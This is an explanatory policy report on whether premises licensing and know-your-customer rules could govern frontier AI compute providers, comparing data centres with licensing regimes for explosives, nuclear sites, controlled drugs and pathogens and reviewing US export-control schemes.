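# Location-based licensing and know-your-customer rules for frontier AI compute providers

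## Who owns, runs and rents frontier AI computing power

Location-based licensing and know-your-customer rules are two ways governments control access to dangerous or sensitive things. A location-based licence, or premises licence, allows a named holder to keep or do something only at a named site. Governments issue such licences for explosives, nuclear material and controlled drugs. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have long followed, require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Policy researchers and some officials want to apply one or both methods to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. They are mainly concerned with the very large amount of compute behind frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

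Location-based licensing and know-your-customer rules do not transfer straightforwardly from explosives to AI compute. A quarry that buys explosives has to take delivery at a place an inspector can visit, whereas an AI developer that rents compute uses the chips remotely over a network, and the chips may be in another country. The reach of either method therefore depends on who owns, runs and rents the machines, and these are often different companies.

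### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. A server is a computer containing several AI chips as well as ordinary processors and memory. Fast network links join servers into a cluster, which can work on one job almost as a single machine. A data centre is the building that supplies clusters with electricity, cooling and external connections. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) described data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators and noted that, with the technology of the time, the chips for a large training run had to be in one location.

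Developers need compute for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × seconds of running time

Twenty thousand chips running for fifty days do the same amount of computation as ten thousand running for a hundred days, if each chip performs equally well. A regulator can set a threshold on the speed of a chip, measured in operations per second, or on the size of a training run, measured in total operations.

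Comparing owners' computing capacity requires a common measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of AI chips, uses H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because a chip's actual performance varies with the task.

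### Five forms of supply

Compute reaches the people who use it in several ways, and each divides ownership and control differently.

| Form of supply | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Who decides what they compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer or its parent, sometimes with investors | Developer or its parent, sometimes with investors | Developer or its parent | Developer |
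| Colocation | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant; the landlord supplies power, cooling and guards | Tenant |
| Whole servers rented | Provider or its landlord | Provider or a finance company | Provider maintains the hardware; customer manages the software | Customer |
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Provider or its landlord | Provider or a finance company | Provider, including the software that divides capacity among customers | Customer |
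| Access to a finished model | Model company or its supplier | Model company or its supplier | Model company or its supplier | Model company; the user only sends requests |

Colocation is renting space in someone else's building for one's own machines. IaaS is renting raw computing capacity over a network, with the customer choosing what software runs on it. Providers often sell whole servers as IaaS too, so the two rows overlap. The difference matters to a regulator mainly because the provider manages less, and so can observe less, when a customer has a whole server to itself.

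The last row is more clearly distinct, because a person who uses a chatbot causes chips in a data centre to calculate but cannot train a new model of their own choosing on them. Heim and colleagues therefore exclude access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. They include companies that supply computing power only to themselves, since an AI developer could otherwise escape any duty by describing its use as internal. They focus on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres, however many buildings it has, whereas premises licensing starts with the individual building.

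A building can also fit more than one category, or move between them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a company can use a private cluster for its own AI work or rent it to another firm. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its capacity to two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A licence that describes a site by its use when it is issued could be out of date within months.

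### A chain across five countries

In a hypothetical example, a property company owns a data centre in country A. An operator headquartered in country B leases the halls, installs the servers and employs the technicians. A finance company in country C owns the chips and leases them to the operator. The operator sells a block of capacity to a reseller in country D, which resells it under its own brand. A developer in country E signs up with the reseller and trains a model remotely.

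Information here is divided among the companies, as ownership is, so any one of them could answer an official's questions honestly and still give an incomplete account. The property company knows the address and how much electricity the tenant uses. The finance company knows which chips it bought and who pays the lease. The operator can see how heavily the machines are working, but its customer is the reseller, not the developer. Only the reseller has a contract with the developer, and only the developer knows what the training run is for.

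Companies can form such chains for ordinary commercial reasons, without meaning to evade a rule. Data centres are expensive, and companies spread the cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, attributes chips to companies "informally" because joint ventures, outside investors and special purpose vehicles (companies that exist to hold one asset) own part of what a technology firm appears to own, including some of xAI's data centres. Other firms pledge their clusters as security for loans. Companies also resell capacity. Microsoft, for example, rents it from neoclouds, the smaller and newer cloud companies that concentrate on AI, and supplies it to its own customers.

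### How concentrated compute is

A small group of American companies owns most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute that chip makers have sold since 2022, and its own TPUs make up about three-quarters of that share. Even fewer companies make the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

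The list of frontier model developers differs from the list of compute owners. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five of these developers were using in December 2025 show how much they rely on other companies' machines.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
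| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, which also rents |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals are wide because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses. OpenAI's figure is more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its fleet, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

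These numbers make regulation through compute providers look promising, because a handful of companies are behind most frontier work. But much of the world's AI compute is used for other work, and a lot of it lies outside the best-known providers. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. This comparison between two sets of estimates is rough, but it agrees with Epoch AI's tentative view in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If the five largest owners hold 71% of the total, the remaining 29% is about five million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what OpenAI was using. Chinese companies, dozens of neoclouds, research institutes and ordinary businesses share that remainder, so none of them has to be large.

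The United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data, puts China's current share at around 11% by electrical power. The first estimate is based on where clusters are located and the second on who owns the chips, so neither measures how much computing power Chinese developers use. For example, China's share in both leaves out capacity that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

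Most countries host little AI computing power that they could license. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 and found that only 39 countries hosted any of their cloud regions (groups of connected data centres in one area). Thirty of those countries had regions that offered GPUs, and the United States and China together had 49 of the 101 such regions. The survey is now three years old, so the exact counts will have changed, and it omitted private clusters and Google's TPUs. Less is known about where chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI's ownership data does not record which country the chips are in, and its separate catalogue of large AI data centres still covers a minority of the estimated stock.

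### Two purposes and two handles

Export controls are the oldest rules affecting who can own, run or rent frontier AI computing power. They forbid people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government's permission, usually a licence. American controls can still apply after an item's first sale, so a later shipment between two foreign countries, or a transfer within one, may also need a licence.

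The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on AI chips. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), BIS has since 2022 restricted exports of advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate.

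These controls aim to keep powerful chips from particular foreign users. Other proposals aim to oversee dangerous AI development, whoever the developer is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one such scheme, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access. The board favours compute as the point of control because large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be withheld while algorithms are easily copied, and officials can measure how much compute a developer has.

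The goals of denying access to compute and overseeing its use can conflict. Denial depends on where a customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it. An American laboratory training a model on American chips in Texas is therefore irrelevant to denial, but it may be the most important case for oversight. A strict denial rule can even make oversight harder. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised BIS against a general ban on renting compute to Chinese companies, partly because it would send them to providers in less regulated countries, where the United States could no longer monitor them.

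For either purpose, a government can base its rules on where the chips are or on who uses them. Rules based on location have firmer legal force. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can most readily impose its rules on machines in its own territory, while other states may contest its attempts to enforce them abroad. Rules based on the customer can be more precise. Heim and Egan compared the two approaches and found that the seller of a physical chip controls its first destination but has little control over who uses it afterwards or for what. A cloud provider can verify a customer's identity, measure how much compute the customer uses and cut off access at any time. The comparison somewhat overstates the cloud's advantage, because it assumes that the provider is willing to check and that the government has authority over the provider. In the five-country chain, both assumptions may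 be false for the government of E.

When users had to be where their machines were, rules on where chips could go and rules on who could use them covered much the same people. Remote access changes this, because a customer in a restricted country can rent a chip that lawfully entered a friendly country and never leaves it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore, in many cases, rent one. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop such rentals through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

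The difficulty goes beyond American law. An inspector in country A could count every chip in the building and confirm its recorded location without knowing that the developer in E exists, while the reseller in D could keep complete and accurate records on that developer without knowing which building its model is being trained in.

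## How licences for dangerous goods are tied to premises

Licensing regimes for explosives, nuclear sites, controlled drugs and dangerous pathogens differ in how closely they tie a licence holder to an address. They also differ in how sellers check whether a buyer's licence is genuine, and undercover investigators have repeatedly exploited weaknesses in these checks.

### Explosives

In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses businesses that import, manufacture or deal in explosives. Under *Licenses and Permits* in the Code of Federal Regulations, they generally need a separate licence for each premises where they do so. A company that only uses explosives, such as a quarry or a demolition firm, instead needs a single user permit, which covers all its sites. American law therefore ties suppliers to an address more tightly than it ties users.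 A user that buys explosives within its home state no more than six times a year can get a cheaper limited permit, which lasts one year instead of three.

An applicant for a licence sends ATF photographs and fingerprints of each "responsible person", and the names of all employees who will be authorised to possess explosives. A responsible person is anyone with the power to direct the company's management and policies on explosives, which can include shareholders and board members. ATF runs its own background checks on both groups and will not accept an employer's check instead. If the law bars one of them from possessing explosives, for example because of a serious criminal conviction, the applicant must remove or reassign that person before ATF can issue the licence.

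The checks on the site are simpler. The applicant must have premises in a US state and storage suited to the class of explosive, and ATF must inspect the storage. The federal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 843*, requires the holder to display the licence on the premises. A holder that moves must notify ATF at least ten days beforehand and obtain an amended licence with the new address. Anyone who buys the business outright needs a new licence, but if control of a licensed company changes through a sale of shares, the company has 30 days to report the change and can keep its licence until it expires.

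Before delivering explosives, a dealer obtains a certified copy of the buyer's licence or permit and checks the identity of the person collecting them. Dealers keep transaction records for five years, and any licence or permit holder must report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it. Holders also keep ATF's notices on whether it has cleared their staff.

Great Britain more clearly separates approval of the buyer from licensing of the site. Under the Explosives Regulations 2014, a buyer needs a police certificate to acquire most explosives, and anyone who manufactures or stores them generally needs a licence for the site. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, licenses manufacture and the larger stores. According to HSE's *Safety requirements*, the local authority must assent before HSE can license a factory or store. The police or the local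 authority license most stores holding less than two tonnes. Licences last up to five years, according to HSE's *Explosives Regulations 2014*.

In most cases the licence holder must keep a minimum distance between the explosives and nearby inhabited buildings. The distance grows with the quantity and the hazard, so the amount a site can hold depends partly on how close those buildings are. According to Worcestershire County Council's *Guidance to applicants* (2025), the distances normally do not apply below 250 kg for the least hazardous type, which includes many fireworks, or below 0.1 kg for explosives that can detonate all at once. The council also asks a company to list the convictions of all its directors.

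### Nuclear sites

Nuclear licensing ties the holder to the site even more closely. Under the UK's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a corporate body can hold a site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences in Great Britain. Under its procedure, it must license the primary user of the site, so a landlord or a distant parent company could not hold the licence on the operator's behalf.

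According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a licence applicant owned by another company must show that it will be the "controlling mind" of the site, with independent authority there, although the parent can supply money and strategy. Any applicant must also have secure rights to occupy and control the land until the end of decommissioning. For a power reactor, which may run for 60 years or more and take decades to dismantle, the lease may have to last several hundred years.

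The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the site and the organisation separately. A site justification report covers the geology, external hazards such as flooding, and the people living nearby. A government department checks the applicant's finances, its insurance and, for a power station, its plan to pay for decommissioning. ONR must also consult the environmental regulator. It can direct the applicant to notify bodies such as water companies and the emergency services, which have three months to comment.

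When ONR assesses the organisation, it checks whether the company has enough in-house expertise to understand and supervise its contractors' work. It may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its management systems as if it already held a licence. This tests more than a background check can, because a company with honest directors may still be unable to run a reactor safely.

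ONR can grant the licence well before construction, and it controls the later stages through hold points, where the company needs ONR's permission to continue. These typically come before the company pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, brings fuel onto the site and starts the reactor. At each one, the company submits a safety case, a documented argument that the next step is safe. ONR can therefore grant the initial licence before the plant's design is finished without committing itself to approving the plant.

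The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Several of them, set out in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017), keep the holder in control of the site. The holder must mark the boundary with a fence or by other suitable means, keep out unauthorised people and submit a plan of the buildings that could affect safety. It cannot sell its freehold or assign its lease without ONR's consent, and it must control lettings and shared occupation so that it remains in charge of the whole site.

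Other conditions require the holder to keep a current record of the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site, provide enough money and staff for safe operation, and appoint a safety committee of at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the operation. ONR can order the holder to shut down any plant or process, and the holder then needs ONR's consent to restart it.

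Within the UK, the licence holder can send most nuclear material only to another site covered by the Act, unless ONR approves a different destination. The holder records the type and amount of material, the packaging, the recipient's name and address and the date of dispatch, and keeps the record for 30 years, or 50 if the material is lost or stolen. ONR publishes a register of current licences, and its map of Great Britain shows fewer than 40 licensed sites. With so few lawful destinations, a sender is unlikely to mistake an unlicensed buyer for a licensed one.

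This degree of control makes changes slow. Extending the boundary, adding an installation or changing the owner requires a new licence, which may take a few months in a simple case and more than a year for a new installation. If ONR revokes a licence while radioactive material remains dangerous, the former operator is still responsible for it, and ONR can continue to direct the operator until the danger has gone.

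### Controlled drugs

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers businesses and professionals who manufacture, distribute, dispense, import or export controlled drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations, *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* (1971), requires a separate registration for each principal place of business where they carry out these activities. The certificate gives the holder's name and address, the permitted activity and the schedules it covers, which are legal categories of drugs based on medical use and potential for abuse. Manufacturers and distributors renew every year, and pharmacies and doctors renew every three years.

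Registration is tied to where drugs are kept or handled, and has little to do with where people make decisions about them. A sales office that holds no stock doesn't need to register, nor does a doctor's second office in the same state if the doctor only writes prescriptions there and keeps no drugs. A parent company that does not handle drugs itself is also not covered, whereas ATF's definition of a responsible person can include the owners of an explosives business.

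Mobile and online services are harder to fit into this arrangement, but the DEA ties both to a fixed address. A clinic that treats addiction can send out a van under its existing registration if the local DEA office approves, but the van must stay in the same state and normally return each day so that staff can lock the drugs away at the clinic. A company that wants to dispense controlled drugs over the internet must be a registered pharmacy and obtain a special modification of its registration, so the drugs still ship from a known building even if the customer is far away.

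When assessing an application to import the most tightly controlled drugs, the DEA considers past convictions, experience and whether the business can prevent diversion to illegal users. If a manufacturer or distributor stores drugs from the two strictest schedules in a vault built after September 1971, the walls, floor and ceiling must be reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick, or an equivalent. The door must resist forced entry for ten man-minutes and lock manipulation for twenty man-hours. The DEA may inspect any applicant's premises, and an inspector can check most of these storage requirements on site.

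Registered businesses must take an inventory at least every two years and report a theft or significant loss within one business day. A seller that does not know whether a buyer is registered must make a good-faith inquiry with the DEA or the state agency. For the strictest schedule of drugs in ordinary medical use, the buyer orders on an official form or its electronic equivalent, and the seller ships only to the registered address on the order.

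Besides confirming that a buyer is registered, manufacturers and distributors must operate a system that detects suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency, and report them to the DEA. These safeguards failed badly during the opioid epidemic. In 2016, Eric Eyre of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported that wholesalers had shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The quantity was a warning sign that a licence check alone could not reveal, since the pharmacy was registered and the pills went to the right address.

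When the DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend a registration without waiting for a hearing. The holder must then surrender its drugs or place them under seal, as the DEA instructs. Because the drugs are in a known building, officials can enforce the suspension by collecting them.

### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory's parent institution applies for registration and appoints a responsible official with authority to make the laboratory comply. Each registration covers one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, as long as the official can supervise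 all of it. The registration lists the agents that the laboratory may hold and the work it may do with them, and lasts at most three years.

The FBI checks the responsible official, the owners of a private institution and everyone who will have access to the agents. Programme officials can inspect the laboratory before registering it. The laboratory writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, keeps an inventory of its stored agents, and records who enters the storage areas.

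The programme leaves less to the supplier's judgement than the explosives and drug regimes do. The sender and recipient fill in a joint form, and one of the two agencies must approve the transfer before shipment. The agency can check its own records to see whether the recipient is registered for that agent at that address. The recipient then reports the arrival within two business days, so a missing package should soon be noticed.

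Living material is harder to control by quantity than drugs or uranium. Bacteria multiply, so someone may be able to take a trace of a culture without the inventory showing a loss. Security therefore depends especially on whom the laboratory admits. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. If the FBI was right, the sender was someone an inspector would have expected to find in the laboratory.

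### Undercover tests of radioactive-material licences

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has used invented companies to test a related system, the licensing of radioactive material for industry and medicine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences, although many states issue their own under agreements with the NRC. The main fear is that someone could use the material in a dirty bomb, which would scatter it with ordinary explosives.

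In the first test, which GAO reported in 2007, investigators applied for licences in the names of two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC issued one within 28 days without visiting the company. When officials in Maryland, which runs its own licensing, wanted to see the other company's premises, GAO withdrew the application. The investigators then altered the NRC licence to remove the limit on quantity and got two suppliers to agree to sell them dozens of industrial gauges containing radioactive material. In response, the NRC tightened its guidance so that licensing staff would visit applicants they did not already know.

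GAO tried again for its 2016 report *Nuclear Security*, using three fictitious companies that rented real but empty premises. Two regulators scrutinised the applicants and their sites and refused them licences. An official from the third visited the site, accepted assurances about security that the company would install later, and issued the licence. The investigators secured an agreement to buy a radioactive source, then altered the licence and secured an agreement to buy another from a second supplier.

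Regulators sort radioactive sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities had to verify the buyer's licence with the regulator, but sellers of category 3 quantities could rely on a copy. Each of GAO's two purchases was in category 3. Together they amounted to category 2, but neither seller could see the other's sale.

The NRC and the states revised their training and guidance on visits after this test. GAO had also recommended closing the gap in licence verification for category 3, but the NRC did not direct its staff to start writing a rule until the end of 2021.

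For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one and sent copies to two suppliers. Both accepted the order, took payment and shipped the material. GAO refused the deliveries and had the material returned safely. It urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences, before the slower rule was ready, and to make licences harder to forge.

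GAO ran too few tests to give a rate of failure, and it designed them to look for weaknesses. The tests found two kinds. More careful site visits could have stopped the applicants in 2007 and 2016, but not the forger in 2022, because the regulator did not know that the supposed licensed site existed. The reliability of a premises regime therefore depends on how well sellers can confirm a licence with the body that issued it.

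### What happened when a site-security law expired

A premises regime can also fail because the law behind it expires. The United States introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing or attacking dangerous chemicals. A facility that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the government, which decided whether the site was high-risk. A high-risk site then had to write a security plan, get it approved and accept inspections, though it did not need a licence in the usual sense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the programme and checked people with access to the chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist.

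Congress had never made the programme permanent. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. About 3,200 high-risk facilities were then in the programme. CISA could no longer make them follow their plans, inspect them without an invitation, or check new staff against the watchlist. Companies no longer had to report acquiring dangerous quantities of chemicals, so CISA's records of where the chemicals were began to go out of date.

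After the lapse, many companies still had their own reasons to keep their fences and cameras, and other safety and environmental laws continued to apply. But CISA could only offer voluntary advice, and it had found at least one security gap in more than a third of its earlier inspections. The lapse mainly shows how a regulator can lose the ability to find and correct such gaps. It does not show how many sites became less secure, because the inspections that might have measured this had stopped.

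### The conditions under which premises licensing works

None of these regimes fully meets all of the following conditions, but each relies on most of them. The same conditions can be used to test a premises licence for AI compute.

1. The hazard is at the site. A blast or a radiation leak begins where the material is, so the walls, distances and neighbours that an official examines are the ones that matter. Drugs fit less well, because they mostly do harm after leaving the premises, and the DEA's site rules are there to stop them leaving illegally.

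2. The goods are hard to use from afar. A buyer has to come to them or take delivery, and either gives officials a physical event to control. A doctor can prescribe from an office with no stock, but the patient still needs the pills.

3. One identifiable holder controls the site and what happens there. ONR goes furthest to secure this, with its rules on the controlling mind, leases and lettings.

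4. An inspector can tell on site whether the holder is complying. Kilograms of explosive and the thickness of a vault wall are easy to measure. A bacterial culture is harder to account for, and the legitimacy of an order for pills is not visible in the storeroom.

5. A transfer leaves a trail, and the seller can check the buyer's licence with the regulator. Approval of each shipment, as for pathogens, is stronger than a look at a register, and a register is stronger than a paper copy.

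6. Buyers cannot defeat a threshold by splitting their purchases. This requires someone to add up sales by different suppliers, which nobody did for GAO's two category 3 sources.

7. The site changes slowly enough for the licence to remain accurate. A reactor may do the same work for 60 years, and even so ONR requires a new licence when its owner or boundary changes.

8. The regulator has lasting legal power over the site, including the power to enter it and stop the activity. The chemical-security programme lost that power when its statute expired, and a regulator has none to begin with over a site in another country.

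## Licensing the data centre

A premises licence for compute would permit a named company to run more than a set amount of AI computing power at a named site, on conditions that an inspector could check there. Large AI data centres seem suited to this because they cannot move, they use a lot of electricity and there are few of them. But the people who train models in them are often elsewhere, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can use it at another location.

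### Compute against the conditions for premises licensing

Most of the danger from frontier AI arises away from the data centre. An explosives store endangers its neighbours, so the law can require a minimum distance between them. A data centre's neighbours face the same noise and the same demand for power and water whether its chips are used to recommend films or to train a model that could help someone build a weapon. The finished model is a set of files, mainly its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines. Site rules would therefore resemble those for controlled drugs more than those for explosives, because their main purpose would be to stop something leaving. Physical security can prevent the theft of chips, but weights can be copied over a network, so the site's cyber security matters at least as much as its locks.

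Chips have to reach the data centre by road, so officials can control their delivery. But a remote customer can start or stop using them without anything physical entering or leaving the site.

An inspector on site could count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare the electricity meter with the declared equipment. Each H100-equivalent needs a little over one kilowatt, based on the earlier figures for OpenAI's fleet. A cluster of 20,000 therefore needs more than 20 megawatts, which its owner could not easily hide from the electricity company. But the inspector could not tell from the servers alone whether they were training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, because that evidence is in the customer's software and the provider's logs.

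Because so few companies design and make AI chips, first sales of the chips are easier to trace than sales of the radioactive gauges that US government investigators bought with altered licences. A chip maker could check a public register of licensed sites before shipping, much as a British sender of nuclear material can. Resales are harder to trace, and companies can resell computing time without shipping anything.

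Compute purchases are also easier to split than purchases of most dangerous goods. A developer could divide its work between several providers, each of which would see only a modest customer. The November 2026 US rule on remote access counts "linked data centers" together, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. This covers an operator that divides its own capacity between sites, but if a developer buys from two unconnected operators, someone would have to add up both purchases.

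A data centre's building and grid connection last for decades, but its operator may replace the chips within a few years and gain or lose customers in a day. A licence based on a single approval would soon be out of date, so the holder would have to report often. A government has ample legal power over data centres on its own territory but very little over those abroad.

### Who would hold the licence

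Premises licensing also needs a single licence holder that controls both the site and what happens there, but with compute, often no one company controls both. In the five-country chain described earlier, the building and the property company were in country A, the operator was from B, the finance company that owned the chips was in C, the reseller was in D and the developer was in E.

If country A followed British nuclear practice and licensed the site's primary user, the operator would hold the licence. The property company controls the land but has no access to the machines' software. The finance company may never have sent anyone to the building. The reseller and the developer are outside the country.

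If the property company instead let its halls to several tenants that each ran their own machines, an arrangement called colocation, country A would have to license every tenant above the threshold. The country could also forbid the landlord to supply large amounts of power to an unlicensed tenant, since the landlord knows how much each tenant uses.

An operator could meet some licence conditions alone, but others depend on companies that the licence does not bind.

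| Condition on the operator | What it could achieve | Which party it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of chips and report changes | Officials learn how much computing power is on site and whether any has gone | The finance company, which might repossess the chips and sell them |
| Maintain physical security | Keeps out thieves and unauthorised visitors | The property company, if it employs the guards |
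| Maintain cyber security | Protects the operator's systems and keeps customers' work separate | The developer, whose own staff could lose the passwords that protect the model |
| Serve only permitted customers | Stops the operator from contracting with a barred company | The developer, whose contract is with the reseller |
| Give notice of large training runs | Officials can ask questions before the run starts | The developer, the only party that knows what the run is for |
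| Suspend service on the regulator's order | Stops the work on these chips | The developer, which may continue elsewhere from a saved copy |

Contracts could close some of these gaps. Country A could require the operator to get the finance company to promise not to remove chips without the regulator's consent. It could also require the operator's contract with the reseller to make the reseller identify its customers and pass on their notices of training runs. If the reseller lied, the operator could cut off its access, and country A could penalise the operator if it had ignored warning signs. But country A would need country D's help to punish the reseller itself.

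A data centre operator can give officials some notice of training runs. It knows how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, so it can multiply these by the chips' peak speed to calculate the largest run the customer could complete. It could report every reservation above a certain size without knowing its purpose. Officials would then receive many reports about work unrelated to frontier AI, and they would have to ask the developer about each one.

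Suspending a licence is less effective here than it is for drugs, where officials can end the supply by collecting the stock. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training in case a machine fails. If country A orders the operator to stop, the developer loses the training done since the last copy and can resume wherever it finds enough chips. The operator may also be unable to stop one developer's work within the reseller's block of capacity without cutting off the reseller's other customers.

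### Developers that own their data centres

A premises licence is much stronger when the developer owns the building and the chips. Every condition in the table then binds the intended party, because the licence holder also knows what each training run is for, controls the saved copies of the model and employs the people who would have to stop the work.

Know-your-customer rules have the opposite weakness, because a developer that uses its own or its parent's chips has no outside customer to identify. By the estimates given earlier, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which rely mainly on such chips, accounted for roughly half of the compute that the five developers were using in December 2025. A government that relied only on customer checks would learn little about several of the world's largest training programmes.

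The regulator loses an independent source of evidence when a developer owns its data centre. When OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Microsoft has its own records of how many chips OpenAI used and when. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, the provider checks the developer's notification, so a developer with its own data centre would be checking itself. The regulator would need to take meter readings, examine logs and interview staff itself, or appoint someone independent to do so.

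A parent company that "owns" its data centres may put them in one subsidiary and its AI laboratory in another, and outside investors may own a share of the sites. A licence held by a subsidiary that only maintained the buildings would not bind the people who choose what to train. Based on the British nuclear test of a "controlling mind", a regulator could license only an entity with real authority over both the site and the work, or make the parent a joint licence holder. Google would need further conditions because it rents chips to Anthropic as well as using them itself.

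### The Data Center Validated End-User authorisation

Between October 2024 and November 2026, American export law included a scheme with many features of a premises licence. BIS normally considers applications to export advanced chips case by case. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) introduced the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorisation, which let BIS approve a foreign data centre in advance. Exporters could then ship chips there without a separate licence for each sale. Sites in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not qualify.

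Applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. They disclosed any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists. For each location, they described the physical security, the limits on access to the computers and the rules for employees. They also submitted a cyber security plan, an account of the network and its suppliers, a plan for handling incidents, and an estimate of how much compute each intended use would require. This estimate could help officials spot a company asking for far more chips than its stated business needed.

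Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments assessed the application. They considered the company's record on export controls and whether it would accept on-site reviews by US officials. The host country's government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely. This requirement was meant to solve the problem of jurisdiction, since American inspectors have no right to enter a building in, say, Kuala Lumpur.

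A successful applicant received a letter setting conditions suited to the risk. These could require it to keep out anyone working for a country or organisation of concern, and to limit the computing power it supplied to them. It could use the chips only at its own authorised sites. Every six months it had to report its stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, and what its customers were doing with their share. It also had to report any material change promptly. BIS could suspend or revoke the authorisation in whole or in part.

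On paper, these terms covered most of the conditions in the table above. But the authorisation was a faster way to get chips, and nobody needed it to operate a data centre. A company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary export licences. BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications. The scheme also did not apply to data centres inside the United States, where most frontier training takes place. Its conditions depended on the chips' export status, so if BIS stopped requiring a licence for a chip, the holder no longer had to observe the conditions attached to that chip, even if the cluster was as powerful as before. A licence meant to control dangerous AI development would have to depend on what the cluster can do.

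BIS soon had to decide who should hold the authorisation, and in January 2025 it split the scheme into universal and national authorisations. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says BIS did this because different companies may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, protect the computer systems and use the computing power. A universal authorisation would let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build in most of the world with one approval, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries. A national authorisation would cover specified locations up to a specified size.

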